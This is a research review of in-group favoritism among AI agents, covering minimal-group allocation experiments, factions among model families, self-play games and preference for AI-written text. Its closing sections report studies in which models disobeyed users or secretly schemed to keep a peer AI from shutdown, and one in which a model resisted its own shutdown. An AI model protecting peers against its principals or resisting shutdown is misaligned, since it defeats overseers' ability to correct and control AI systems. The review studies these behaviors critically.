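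Some of the explanations models give for their choices are wrong. In the variant where cooperating always earned more points, Claude 3.5 wrote that defecting would guarantee it at least 7 points, but it would have received 3 if its partner also defected. Word counts can also mislead. The instruction-tuned models in *SODE* used about three cooperative words for every word about defection, compared with 1.3 for the reasoning models, yet they adjusted less to their partners' behavior. A more informative test is to change one incentive, such as whether another round will follow, and see whether the choice changes.

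### Why a single call leaves nothing to gain

In the simplest experiments, a researcher sends a model one prompt, records the answer and keeps nothing for the next call. No partner can repay the model later, and its choice can't help or hurt its reputation unless the next prompt mentions it. In *SODE*, the future opponents who would supposedly see the model's choice existed only in the prompt. The points a model earns are usually just text as well. De Melo and colleagues told the models about a $30 lottery, as they had told human participants, but the prize had no consequences for the models.

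A model may still respond to such a description, because it learned from human writing in which favors are returned and reputations matter, or because it tries to score well in the game as described. That resembles the habitual concern for reputation that Yamagishi sees in people. But such a response can't show that the agent seeks repayment for itself. An agent can actually be repaid only if something carries over between interactions, such as a log, a shared file or a partner that remembers. Many experiments that sort AI agents into arbitrary groups also ask for a single choice. No fellow member will return a favor in these experiments, so any favoritism must come from the wording of the prompt or something the model learned in training.

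## AI agents sorted into arbitrary groups

In most experiments that sort AI agents into minimal groups, the agents make only one choice. Chen's October 2026 study first gave its agents a shared history, so it can show how much of their favoritism comes from a group's name and how much from the groups' past behavior. It covered fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models in about 4,400 small societies. Chen concludes that agents copy the behavior they have seen in their group. The results are evidence against a fixed attachment to the group, but many of them would look the same if the agents were repaying favors.

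### Ten rounds, then single decisions

In the core experiments, a society has eight agents in two groups with names like Blue and Gold. Chen reshuffled the group names for every society so that none could carry a meaning of its own. The agents know one another as A1 to A8. In each of ten rounds, every agent divides ten points between two others, one from each group. Each agent sees a log of what it gave and received. For example, an agent might read that A7 from the Blue team gave it 4 points and gave the other 6 to A2, also Blue.

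After the ten rounds, each agent makes a series of one-shot decisions about how to divide points between a fellow member and an outsider. Each decision is a separate call that doesn't include the agent's earlier answers. The decisions come in matched pairs that differ in only one respect, such as whether the prompt includes the log. Chen measures favoritism as the fellow member's points minus the outsider's, so a split of 8 and 2 counts as 6.

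The label effect is the increase in favoritism when an agent sees the group names but no log, compared with seeing neither. The history effect is the further increase when the agent sees the log as well as the names. In some decisions, both candidates are newcomers, and a single line in the log records that they have joined but not yet interacted with anyone.

### What happens when giving has a cost

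Chen ran two versions of the task. In the free version, the agent must give away all ten points, as in every earlier minimal group study of language models that Chen could find. In the costly version, it can keep points for itself.

Twelve of the fifteen OpenAI models had a label effect above 3 points when giving was free. Among those twelve, the median effect fell from about 6 points to about 2 when giving had a cost. The table shows nine of the eighteen models.

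| Model | Label effect, free | Label effect, costly | History effect, costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.2 | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.9 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.2 | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.6 | 2.3 | 7.8 |
| o3 | 4.5 | 1.3 | 7.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

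With costly giving, the history effect was positive for 13 of the 15 OpenAI models and was roughly 3.5 to 8 points for 11 of them. The effect grew with the number of rounds, though for GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna it was close to its maximum after only two. It also extended to the newcomers. For GPT-4.1 mini, it was 3.5 points with newcomers and 3.8 with agents it had played with.

These figures mix partiality with generosity. An agent that keeps 7 points can use only 3 to favor anyone. Without a log, the models kept between 3.4 and 8.7 points on average, and with a log, nearly all of them kept less than 3. Suppose an agent gives its fellow member 3 points and keeps the rest, then gives that member all 10 after seeing the log. The history effect is 7, even though the agent is no more partial than before. Terra's numbers are compatible with this pattern, since it already gave almost everything to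 its own group when giving was free. So for some models, the log may have mainly made agents more willing to give to members, and someone returning favors would behave the same way.

The label effect in the free version is hard to explain by repayment. The prompt told agents that "you receive nothing either way", which should discourage any agent hoping for a return. But when Chen deleted that sentence, the share of all-or-nothing splits fell from more than half to a quarter. Chen argues that a free choice between two labeled strangers encourages the model to act out its membership. Blank makes a similar objection to the human experiments, that people use the labels because the task gives them no other basis for choosing.

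A language model may also recognize the experiment from its training text. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, gave a minimal group task to gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, sometimes naming the experiment in the prompt. With Klee and Kandinsky groups, the model refused to divide anything by group 14% of the time when the task looked routine and 24% when the prompt named the study. With invented groups based on a coin flip, naming the study lowered refusals from 19% to 10%. When the prompt named the study and the model answered, it favored its own group by 22 to 25% of the points with the Klee and Kandinsky groups and by 13 to 15% with the invented groups. Recall of the textbook result could explain the difference, but so could the refusals, which removed a different share of answers from each condition.

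### Models that split evenly, and prompts that change the result

GPT-6 Astra gave 5 points to each candidate in 590 of 592 decisions after live play. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 also divided points evenly, whether or not giving had a cost. An operator therefore can't assume that a group name will make a current model favor its own group. Chen did not test the most capable Claude model, and fifteen of the eighteen models came from OpenAI.

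The wording of the prompt changed the results considerably. Chen tested four versions, including one in plain prose and one that replaced "group" with "team". In the free task, the label effect varied by 3 to 5 points between versions, and "team" raised GPT-5.4 and Terra to the maximum of 10. In the costly task, plain prose reduced GPT-4.1 mini's history effect from 3.8 to −0.1. Nine stronger models kept a history effect above 2 points under every wording, and Chen makes the strong form of the claim only for those nine.

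### Recognizing a name

Agents often kept favoring their own group when the prompt no longer labeled the two candidates. They may have recognized the candidates from the log, which still listed them by name and group, so this result does not show that the bias would last without group labels.

To check, Chen gave the same two candidates new handles and left the log unchanged. With the labels hidden, favoritism fell to about zero on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models. On Claude Haiku 4.5, it fell from 6.6 points to 0.1. With the labels visible, the new handles made no real difference on 11 of the 15 models and changed favoritism by at most 1.4 points on the other four.

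So an agent needs a name or a label to favor anyone. That matters for oversight, but it doesn't help identify the motive. An agent would need to tell the candidates apart whether it valued its group, copied it or repaid favors.

### Copying the group or repaying it

The main evidence for norm conformity comes from six invented logs, which Chen used in place of the ten live rounds. The agents then made costly decisions about named candidates whose labels were hidden. The table compares these decisions with what two simple agents would do. One copies how its group has treated the two sides, and the other gives most to whoever has given most to it.

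| What the log shows | A copier favors | A repayer favors | Range of average favoritism, 15 OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each group favors itself | Its own group | Its own group | 1.1 to 9.0 |
| Everyone splits evenly | Neither | Neither | 0.0 to 1.6 |
| The agent's group favors the other group | The other group | Depends on what outsiders gave | −9.0 to −0.8 |
| Each group favors itself, but this fellow member was stingy to the agent and this outsider generous | Its own group | The outsider | −8.9 to 4.3 |
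| Only the agent's own giving, which favored its group | Its own group | Neither | 0.2 to 8.2 |
| Only the other agents' giving, with each group favoring itself | Its own group | Its own group | 0.8 to 8.4 |

The even-split script is the best evidence against a fixed attachment. Agents that valued their group for its own sake should have kept favoring it, but the agents in this script hardly did. But hiding the labels may have made this evidence look stronger than it is. In the script with the generous outsider, showing the labels moved mid-sized models such as GPT-4.1 back toward favoring their own group. The label effect of about 2 points also appeared before the agents had seen anyone act, so they can't have copied it from their group.

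The reversal in the third row is the most striking result, because it occurred on all fifteen models. Whether it supports copying depends on how the outsiders behaved, which Chen does not specify when describing the script. If fellow members gave the agent 2 points at a time and outsiders gave it 8, both a copier and an agent that repays favors would switch to the outsiders. If outsiders also gave it only 2, only a copier would switch, because an agent that repays favors would have no reason to prefer either side. The reversal does show that the models were not just repeating what they had read about minimal groups, since nothing in that literature would lead them to favor the other side.

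The format of the log makes the two explanations even harder to separate. Chen writes that each allocation goes into the logs of the agents involved, and that an agent ends up with about thirty entries. An agent makes one allocation per round and receives two on average, which accounts for all thirty. If the scripted logs follow the same format, an agent sees what other members did only when they were giving points to it, so its evidence of the group's norm is also a record of the favors it has received. In that case, the last row of the table can't distinguish copying from repaying, although Chen uses it to show that agents learn the norm from other members.

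The log of the agent's own giving is more informative because it contains no favors to return. Thirteen of the fifteen models still favored their group by 4.5 to 8.2 points, or 66% to 94% of their favoritism with the full log. Repayment does not explain this, and neither does following other members, since the log did not show what the others had done. The agents were continuing their own apparent habit. Language models tend to continue patterns in their input, which may also have contributed to the reversal if the script included the agent's own gifts to outsiders.

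The script with a generous outsider produced the opposite result. In it, a fellow group member had always given the agent 0 to 2 points, while the outsider had given it 8 to 10, even though each group otherwise favored its own members. Eleven models preferred the outsider, and the four smallest stayed with their group. Chen attributes the eleven models' choice to the candidates' individual reputations. However, the records describe how each candidate had treated this particular agent, so direct repayment is the simpler explanation. A test of reputation would need a log of how the candidates had treated other agents.

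Chen calls GPT-6 Astra "a pure conformist." In live play it began by splitting evenly, as did all the other agents, and it kept doing so. When given a log in which each group favored itself, it showed 5.6 points of favoritism. This fell to 5.0 points when it saw only what others had given, and to 0.2 when it saw only its own giving. An agent that only repaid what others gave would produce the same results.

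Claude Opus 5.5 fits neither description. It favored outsiders when its group did (−3.2) and preferred the generous outsider (−4.0), but it barely favored its own group when that was the norm (0.8). It apparently tends not to favor its own group, even when the other members do so or are generous.

### Betrayal and changing groups

In later experiments, Chen ran ten live rounds and then scripted what happened next. In one, two named members of the agent's own group targeted it for five rounds while the rest went along with it. On 12 of the 15 OpenAI models, giving to uninvolved members of the group then collapsed. The agents mostly kept 8 or 9 of their 10 points and did not switch to giving to outsiders. People similarly stop contributing to a group that no longer gives them anything.

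The perpetrators could repair the damage by apologizing or returning the points, and the rest of the group could repair it by publicly reprimanding them. On Terra, favoritism fifteen rounds later was 2.3 points with no repair, 6.1 after an apology, 6.9 after the points were returned, and 9.3 after a reprimand. Chen takes the reprimand's larger effect as a sign that agents respond to norms. But the reprimand came from the uninvolved members, whom the agent was now deciding about. Unlike an apology from the perpetrators, it gave the agent a reason to expect better treatment from those members.

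In another experiment, agents in three groups of unequal wealth were offered a free move to a different group. Eight models never accepted, and six more accepted at most 10% of the time. Agents in the poor group explained staying by saying that members had "consistently reciprocated my support". This explanation cites repayment, but an agent's stated reason is weak evidence of why it stayed.

The agents' behavior after a move is more informative. Regardless of the agent's choice, Chen continued the story as if it had joined another group, then asked it to divide points between a stranger from its old group and one from its new group. Fourteen of the fifteen models favored the new group. An agent returning past favors would have preferred the old group, whose members had supported it. Copying can explain the switch if the agent has learned that everyone favors their current group. Bounded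 generalized reciprocity can also explain it, because a person who changes groups should expect favors from the new one. The scripted rounds after the move may also have given the agent a reason to like its new group.

The models differed in how they treated partners they had already played with. Five of them, including o3 and GPT-6 Astra, kept rewarding members of the old group who had been good to them. Terra and the GPT-4.1 models gave to the new group instead. Terra also kept telling the experimenter that it belonged to the old group while giving its points to the new one, which is hard to explain if felt identity drives the giving.

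The questionnaires in these experiments covered belonging, warmth and mood, but not what the agents expected others to give them, so they can't show whether favoritism rose and fell with expectations, as it did in the human stag hunt.

### Studies that describe the bias as identity

Earlier in 2026, two papers by Messi Lee compared favoritism among AI agents with human social identity. In *Human-Like In-Group Bias in Instruction-Tuned Language Model Agents*, Lee (2026) ran societies of 20 agents for 500 turns on six small open-weight models. Half the agents belonged to a group called Kappa and half to one called Tilon. On each turn, one agent met a randomly chosen partner and could compliment them, cooperate, offer an alliance, stay neutral, gossip or criticize. Fixed rules turned these actions into trust scores between 0 and 1, and the agents could see their own scores.

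When the prompt hid the partner's group, the difference between trust in fellow members and trust in outsiders stayed within 0.008 of zero. When the prompt showed both agents' groups, the difference rose to between 0.014 and 0.100, depending on the model. Mentioning the groups only at the top of each turn, rather than also beside every name in the list of trust scores, preserved between 34% and 80% of the effect. Lee interprets this as the salience effect from social psychology, in which a group identity influences people only when something brings it to mind.

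But the result is consistent with any motive for favoritism, because an agent can't favor members of its group if it can't identify them. Lee's agents mentioned the groups in 7 to 31% of their stated reasons when the labels were visible and in about 1% or less when they were hidden. This shows that the agents used the labels, but it doesn't show why they did.

Trust grew over 500 turns partly because the simulation automatically raised both agents' trust in each other after a compliment or an act of cooperation, whether or not the partner chose to return the favor. The agents' choices are better evidence. Qwen3, the most biased model, stayed neutral 30 percentage points more often with outsiders than with members. Visible labels left Falcon agents' trust in members at 0.67 but lowered their trust in outsiders from 0.67 to 0.62. Falcon agents therefore penalized outsiders, whereas people in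 minimal groups mostly give extra to members.

Lee also ran a version in which agents could cooperate or offer an alliance only twice in every ten of their turns. Average bias was lower on all six models, falling from 0.100 to 0.062 on Qwen3 and from 0.033 to 0.009 on Llama. Lee had expected scarcity to increase bias, as it does between human groups in conflict. The drop resembles the one Chen found when giving had a cost, although a cap on helpful actions also limits how differently agents can treat the groups.

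Chen cites Lee's study as one that mistook name recognition for a lasting bias. That criticism does not fit the study's finding that the bias was close to zero when labels were hidden. Lee separately warned that audits would not reveal the bias by counting the agents' compliments or criticisms, because it lay in who received them.

Lee's other paper, *Toward a Social Psychology of AI*, reports a simpler experiment. According to Chen, agents were sorted into arbitrary groups and then made a single allocation in which they gave up nothing of their own. *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues, 2026) cites it as a reproduction of the human minimal group effect. Copying past behavior can't explain an effect of this kind because the agents have no history to copy, but Chen's results suggest the effect would be much smaller if agents had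 to give something up.

Caticha and colleagues' own simulation shows how a bias like this could spread without anyone expecting repayment, since its agents receive no payoffs. In it, 100 simple learning agents exchange opinions and come to trust those who agree with them. Some agents overestimate how much they agree with those who share their arbitrary label and underestimate how much they agree with everyone else. When this distortion is common and strong enough, trust divides along the labels, and at the highest levels it does so regardless of the agents' opinions.

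Agents can also show favoritism by accepting a peer's answer, which brings no obvious return. In *Truth or Tribe*, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent an invented persona and a question, then showed it conflicting answers from two peers, one with a similar persona and one with a dissimilar one. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B all adopted wrong answers more often from the similar peer, even when they had first answered correctly. The bias grew as the gap in similarity between the two peers widened, and it nearly disappeared when the researchers removed the persona descriptions. These were not minimal groups, however, and Deschrijver and Ramsey's experiments showed that people can prefer similar individuals without being in a group with them.

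In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) tested arbitrary groups by telling 12 open-weight models that they belonged to Group Blue, then showing them seven peers who all gave the same wrong answer. The models adopted that answer 16.4% of the time when the peers were also Blue and 4.2% when the peers were Green, compared with 13.3% when nobody had a group. Swapping the colors gave nearly the same result. In a human experiment with a similar design, the rates were 58% for peers in the same group, 8% for peers in the other group, and 32% without groups.

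This complicates Chen's conclusion. The seven peers behaved identically in both conditions, so the label alone determined whether the models followed them. A theory of conformity therefore has to explain why agents follow their own group rather than another. The social identity account explains this by noting that people who see themselves as group members look to other members for guidance. Expected repayment doesn't explain it, because agreeing with a wrong answer benefits no one. The effect nearly vanished when the models reasoned before answering. They then adopted the wrong answer 8.0% of the time when it came from Blue peers and 4.8% when it came from Green peers, compared with 6.7% when there were no groups.

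### The missing test

In humans, researchers tested expected repayment most directly by varying whether the partner knew the participant's group. No published study appears to have done this with AI agents. Lee and Chen hid group labels from the agent making the decision, but every explanation of favoritism depends on that agent knowing the labels.

The experiment closest to the knowledge test is in *HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026), which rebuilds twelve classic human experiments for AI agents. One of them, by Gagnon and Bourhis, varied whether the person dividing the rewards depended on others for their own outcome. Like the experiment by Karp and colleagues, it changes whether anyone can repay that person, not whether the partner can recognize a fellow member. Across the twelve experiments, the agents matched human results inconsistently, and the way researchers described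 the participant to the model had a large effect. Any version of the knowledge test would therefore need several wordings.

Chen's setup could be adapted by adding one sentence to the prompt. An agent would divide points among itself, a newcomer from its own group and a newcomer from the other group. In the common knowledge condition, the prompt would tell the agent that both newcomers will learn its group, and in the unilateral condition that neither will. As with people, less favoritism in the unilateral condition would suggest that agents favor their own group because they expect to be repaid. Imagawa et al. checked after each game whether participants knew what their partner had been told about their group, and asked what they expected the partner to do. An AI version would need both questions, asked in separate calls so that they could not influence how the agent divides the points.

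A second change would distinguish agents that copy their group from agents that repay favors. The log would show the agent's fellow members giving generously to outsiders, and both groups giving the agent the same small amount. An agent that repays favors would have no reason to prefer either group, while one that copies its group would favor the outsiders.

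## When the groups are AI and human, or different model families

Companies have begun to use AI agents to supervise and grade other agents, so an agent's preference for other AIs over people, or for its own model family over others, matters more than a preference for the Blue team over the Gold team. A supervisor that favored the agents it was checking would be of little use to its principal. A model may also have learned something about AIs, people and model families before any experiment begins. Its training text includes fiction about AIs and humans as well as people's opinions of particular models, and its developer has probably trained it to treat people well.

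### Humans as the other group

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, repeated the matrix experiment with 64 agents running on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. In one condition, they divided the agents at random into two groups of 32. In the other, they put all 64 in one group and told them that the other group was entirely human.

Each of the three matrices had thirteen columns. Column 1 was best for the fellow member, column 13 was best for the outsider, and column 7 treated them equally. The matrices differed in how much the outsider lost for each point the fellow member gained. The table shows the average column the agents chose.

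| Outsider's loss per point gained by the fellow member | Other group also AI | Other group human |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 4.67 | 6.73 |
| 1 point | 4.17 | 6.72 |
| Half a point | 2.84 | 6.95 |

When both recipients came from the same group, the averages were between about 6.5 and 7. The agents therefore favored their own group when everyone was an AI, but not when the other group was human. In the one-for-one matrix, an average of 4.17 means about 15 points for the fellow member and 9 for the outsider. Tajfel's schoolboys, with a similar matrix, gave fellow members 13 or 14 points and outsiders 9 or 10.

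Neither of the main explanations predicts that the bias would vanish. Under the social identity account, the distinction between AIs and humans should matter more to an AI than the one between Group A and Group B, so the bias should have grown. Under bounded generalized reciprocity, agents expect favors only from their own group, so they should still have favored it. Wang and colleagues propose that the model learned a norm about how to treat humans, which suppresses the bias whenever it believes a human is involved. That resembles the norm account of the human experiments. However, the agents split the points about evenly rather than favoring the humans.

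The experiment is weaker evidence of loyalty among AIs than the paper's title suggests, because the researchers gave every agent the persona of a boarding-school student, with a name, an age, interests and personality traits. One agent explained that an extreme choice rewarded "my classmate in Group A". The all-AI condition was therefore an ordinary minimal group experiment with imaginary students, so its bias doesn't show any attachment to AIs as such.

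The bias also returned when agents doubted that their counterpart was human. This matters in practice because an agent that mistakes a real person for a simulation may treat that person worse. But it isn't evidence that the agents prefer AIs to humans, because an agent with this doubt doesn't believe it is shortchanging a human.

The study also does not rule out that the agents expected repayment. The prompt told them that they would receive nothing from their own choices but that their final outcome depended on what others gave them. Karp and colleagues found that favoritism among people disappeared when they removed this dependence. The agents also could not keep any points for themselves, a restriction that made label effects much larger in Chen's experiments. Even with that restriction, several newer models in Chen's experiments showed no label effect, so a result from GPT-4o mini may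 not apply to them.

### Factions among model families

A model family is a developer's line of related models, such as Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents from different families split into factions when they can see each other's family. They put 9, 12 or 25 agents from three to five open-weight families into two games. In the election game, at least three quarters of the agents had to vote for the same leader within 20 rounds. In the exclusion game, about two thirds of them had to agree on one agent to remove, repeating this until only a few were left. In each round, every agent voted and sent a message to two others. The group succeeded or failed as a whole, and the rules did not reward agents for supporting their own family.

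The agents saw no model family names in some runs and the true names in others. In a third set, the researchers shuffled the names so that every agent had a false one. The researchers also repeated the labeled runs with colors such as teal and coral in place of family names.

To detect factions, they recorded how often an agent adopted the vote of another agent that had just written to it. A standard algorithm then sorted the agents into clusters that tended to agree, and the researchers compared the clusters with the families. A score near 0 means that the clusters have nothing to do with the families, and 1 means that the two coincide. These are the scores for nine agents with three in each family:

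| What the agents saw | Clusters compared with | Election | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | True families | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| True family names | True families | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| False family names | Announced families | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| False family names | True families | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Shuffled colors | Colors | 0.28 | 0.95 |
| Shuffled colors | True families | −0.03 | −0.05 |

The agents formed factions around the displayed labels, even when the labels were false, and also around colors. Across all group sizes, the researchers found factions in all 24 experiments with model family names and in none of the 12 without labels.

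The models often didn't know their real family, so the results don't show that they ignored it. When Del Giudice and colleagues asked the models which family they belonged to without giving them a label, only 35% of the answers were correct. After a false label, 78% of the answers repeated it and 11% gave the true family. The experiment shows that a prompt can give a model a group membership, but not how a model would behave if it were sure of its real family.

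The factions hurt the groups' performance. In the two games, groups with true labels needed on average 30% more rounds and produced 55% more text, and their success rate fell from 96% to 81%. In another version, the elected leader's answer to a difficult science question counted as the group's answer. Groups of nine were right 82% of the time without labels and 75% with true ones. In one of these games, a Qwen agent that had the right answer voted for another Qwen agent with a wrong one, reasoning that "Qwen models are usually reliable". A round later, it switched to the wrong answer after hearing it from two Qwen agents. The principal gets a worse answer in such cases, although this isn't collusion, since no agent gained anything.

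That agent's stated reason is a belief about quality, rather than loyalty or hope of repayment. Such beliefs can't explain the color-based factions, because nobody associates a color such as teal with a model's reliability.

Expected repayment could still explain the favoritism. Del Giudice and colleagues describe the games as having no stakes, but the election prompt said that the leader would be the group's only direct channel to humans and would pass on the humans' orders. An agent might have expected better treatment from a leader with its own label. One agent that believed it was a GPT model wrote that supporting a Qwen representative "weakens our collective influence". Each agent also saw the others' labels, so the setup resembles the common knowledge condition, in which repayment and identity predict the same behavior. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could show an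 agent the others' labels and tell it that they cannot see its own.

The labels may also have helped agents coordinate. To remove one of nine agents, six have to name the same one, and without labels they have little basis for choosing. "Let's start with the GPT agents" is an obvious proposal even for an agent with no attachment to any family. This could explain why the factions were sharper in the exclusion game. If so, the labels helped agents agree within a faction but made it harder for the whole group to agree, since labeled groups were slower and failed more often than unlabeled ones.

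### Playing against oneself

Copies of one model have more in common than members of any human group. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, tested whether models cooperate more when they believe they are playing against themselves. In each of 20 rounds, two players received 10 points each and decided how many to put into a pot, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. They told each model either that it was playing "another AI agent" or that it was playing itself. In the first two studies, GPT-4o actually played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3, so models told they were playing themselves were being deceived. The prompts also told the models to put the common good first, told them to put their own payoff first, or gave neither instruction.

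The table shows how much the average contribution changed when a model believed it was playing itself.

| Model and study | Both players told to pursue the common good | Both told to pursue their own payoff |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, first study | −2.3 | +3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, first study | −0.4 | +3.3 |
| GPT-4o, second study | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, second study | −0.3 | +0.5 |

In the second study, Long and Teplica reworded the prompts and stopped repeating the opponent's identity in every round or asking for reasons. Nearly all the differences then fell below one point, and in both studies several were not statistically significant. In the first study, Claude Sonnet 4 had sometimes treated the repeated reminders as suspicious, so the reminders may have caused part of that study's larger effect.

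In the first study, models with selfish instructions mostly gave more to their copies, while models with cooperative instructions mostly gave less. A model that valued its copies should give more to them whatever its instructions.

The selfish players' generosity could be explained by an expectation that their opponent would make the same choice. Against an independent opponent, a player gets back only 0.8 points for each point contributed. If the opponent always makes the same choice, the player gets back 1.6, so even a selfish player does best by contributing everything. This reasoning resembles the illusion of control that Jin and colleagues found in people, but expecting matching choices would be quite reasonable for two copies of a model with the same prompt. Models occasionally remarked that their opponent had similar reasoning abilities. But this doesn't explain why models with cooperative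 instructions gave less. Long and Teplica suggest that these models may have been wary of being exploited, but are uncertain about the cause.

In a third study, four real copies of the same model played together with identical instructions, and the researchers varied only whether they told the models they were playing copies of themselves. When told, Claude Sonnet 4 with cooperative instructions and Qwen3 with selfish instructions each gave up to 2.5 points more. For Claude, this was the reverse of its earlier behavior. Llama 4 with selfish instructions gave less, and GPT-4o showed no significant change.

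These results don't show that models consistently favor themselves. The study also had no condition in which a model believed it was playing a human or a different named model, so some of the effect could come from giving the opponent any name at all.

### A preference for AI-written text

A model could favor AIs over people without reacting to group membership. In a 2025 PNAS paper, Laurito and colleagues had language models choose consumer products, academic papers and films based on short descriptions, some written by people and some by language models. The models tended to choose the options that a language model had described. Laurito and colleagues warn that AI systems might come to discriminate against humans as a class.

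Whether this counts as favoritism depends on what the models were responding to. A model that sees only two descriptions can favor the AI's only because of something in the text, such as its style or the details it includes. There is a similar dispute about why models that grade writing give higher marks to their own. Del Giudice and colleagues cite one study that links this preference to the models' ability to recognize their own text, and another that attributes it to familiarity. In the second explanation, a model gives higher marks to text it finds predictable, including its own.

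Switching the authors' names can show whether a model is responding to style or showing favoritism. If it still prefers AI-written text that is attributed to a person, it is responding to the style, but if its preference follows the name, it is showing favoritism. Del Giudice and colleagues did something similar when they shuffled the names of the model families. They also measured how predictable each agent's messages were to the models behind the other agents. Messages from a model's own family were slightly more predictable, but this was just as true in the runs without labels, where no factions formed. Style therefore doesn't explain the factions that formed when labels were shown. It could still explain the choices in the PNAS paper, because picking the better product description depends much more on the writing than picking a leader does.

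A model's preference for a style resembles the preference for similar individuals that Deschrijver and Ramsey found in people. The model can have it without expecting anything from the author, or even knowing that the author was an AI. The effect on a person whose product loses out is the same whatever the motive.

### Protecting another model from shutdown

The experiments described so far involved points, votes and product descriptions. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) put models in a situation where favoring another AI meant disobeying the user. A fictional company gave a model a routine task, such as evaluating a second AI, that would lead to the second AI's shutdown if done properly. Nobody asked the model to protect the second AI, which the researchers call its peer. All eight models named in the paper, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude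 Opus 4.5, sometimes disobeyed their instructions in order to keep the peer running.

The researchers varied the relationship by changing the model's record of its past dealings with the peer. A follow-up by the same team, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, describes the three records, each covering 47 rounds of economic games unrelated to the assignment.

| The record | Good peer | Neutral peer | Bad peer |
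|---|---|---|---|
| Overall trust score, out of 10 | 9.5 | 5.2 | 2.1 |
| Share of the tripled money the peer returned in the trust game | 60–70% | 30–40% | 5–15% |
| Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | 14 of 15 rounds | 7 of 15 rounds | 2 of 15 rounds |

Models protected good peers more often than bad ones. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash protected a good peer in 99.7% of trials in one scenario. All seven models in the version of the study that Kahn describes also protected bad peers to some degree.

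Published accounts differ on the exact rate for bad peers. Lifeboat Foundation's *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* puts it at 15% for Gemini 3 Flash. An independent replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, ran 50 trials for each combination of model, scenario and peer, and found the same trend from bad to good peers in most scenarios. Its rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original ones, but some of its rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 points. With 50 trials, chance alone would rarely shift a rate by more than about 14 points, so something else had probably changed, perhaps because Google had updated the model in the meantime. The direction of the effect is more reliable than any single percentage.

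### Why a hostile peer is hard to explain by repayment

A model that protects a good peer may be returning past favors or hoping for new ones. Neither motive explains well why it would protect a bad peer. The model has no favors to return, since the peer sent little and gave back less. It also has little reason to hope for future favors, because the peer's record includes the statement that it "does not reciprocate fairly". The peer cooperated in two of fifteen rounds, which suggests a chance of cooperation far below the 50% that the player in the earlier worked example needed.

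Reputation doesn't explain much of the model's loyalty either. The scenarios contained no other AIs that might hear of that loyalty and reward it, and the humans who might find out were the people whose instructions the model was disobeying.

Bounded generalized reciprocity can explain why a person helps an unpleasant fellow member, since other members may be kind later. If models thought of AIs as that sort of group, they would have some reason to help even a hostile member. But the scenarios didn't mention any other members who could return the favor. A defender of the theory would have to say that the models acted from a habit that operates even where repayment is impossible, which is how Yamagishi's theory explained favoritism that survived anonymity in the human experiments.

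So the protection of bad peers, however rare, probably has some other cause, which need not be loyalty to AIs. For the behavior behind the 99.7% figure, the researchers tested whether the rate was above zero, not whether models protect an AI more often than they protect other things. A model that sometimes hesitates to let anything valuable be destroyed would also produce a rate above zero.

The gap between good and bad peers, however, is what repayment predicts. If the 15% figure is roughly right, most of the protection that Gemini 3 Flash gave to good peers depended on how they had behaved. A fixed attachment to other AIs would have produced similar rates of protection for both. The result also resembles Chen's experiment in which most models preferred an outsider who had been generous to them over a fellow member who had been stingy.

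But a record of returning favors also makes a peer look fair and useful, so a model might decide that the peer deserves to continue, or that the company would be wrong to lose it. To test for repayment alone, an experimenter could show the model how the peer had treated other agents. The model would respond just as strongly to that record if it were protecting deserving peers, but less strongly if it were repaying favors.

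The follow-up study replaces the games with a record of small talk about the weather, travel, languages and astronomy. The peer in that record has done the model no favors, so protecting it wouldn't be repayment in any ordinary sense. Friendly conversation might still lead a model to expect cooperation, though.

### Aversion to harm, role-play and the design of the scenarios

The researchers don't claim to know the cause. Kahn reports that the paper lists several possibilities: role-playing, patterns in the training data, an overgeneralized idea of harm from safety training, and possibly a real motive to preserve other models. In AI News' *AI models lie, cheat and steal to protect other models* (2026), Peter Wallich, a researcher at the Constellation Institute who did not take part in the study, calls the idea of solidarity among models a bit too anthropomorphic.

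Aversion to harm would explain why models protect even a hostile peer. Developers train models not to hurt people, and a model might extend that caution to anything described as an agent with a history and relationships. Claude Haiku 4.5's behavior fits this explanation best. It openly refused to do tasks that would end in the peer's shutdown, calling them "unethical" and "harmful". It also argued that the peer deserved an appeal and mentioned their trusting relationship. These stated reasons are weak evidence of what caused the refusal, but we would expect a model with moral objections to refuse openly. Aversion to harm doesn't explain why a bad peer got less protection, unless models also judge how much each peer deserves.

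Role-play could account for both results. The model reads that it is an AI at a company, that it has a trusted partner, and that its own work will lead to the partner's shutdown. In fiction, a character in that position usually tries to save the partner, and tries harder for a friend than for an enemy. A model that continued the story this way would behave like one that repays favors. Kahn also reports that Gemini 3 Pro resisted its own shutdown in 31% of trials with a peer present and in 1% without one. One reason Gemini 3 Flash gave for avoiding shutdown was that the other agent would be left alone. Concern for the peer would explain this, as Fortune (2026) suggests, but so would role-play, because adding a companion makes the scenario more like such a story.

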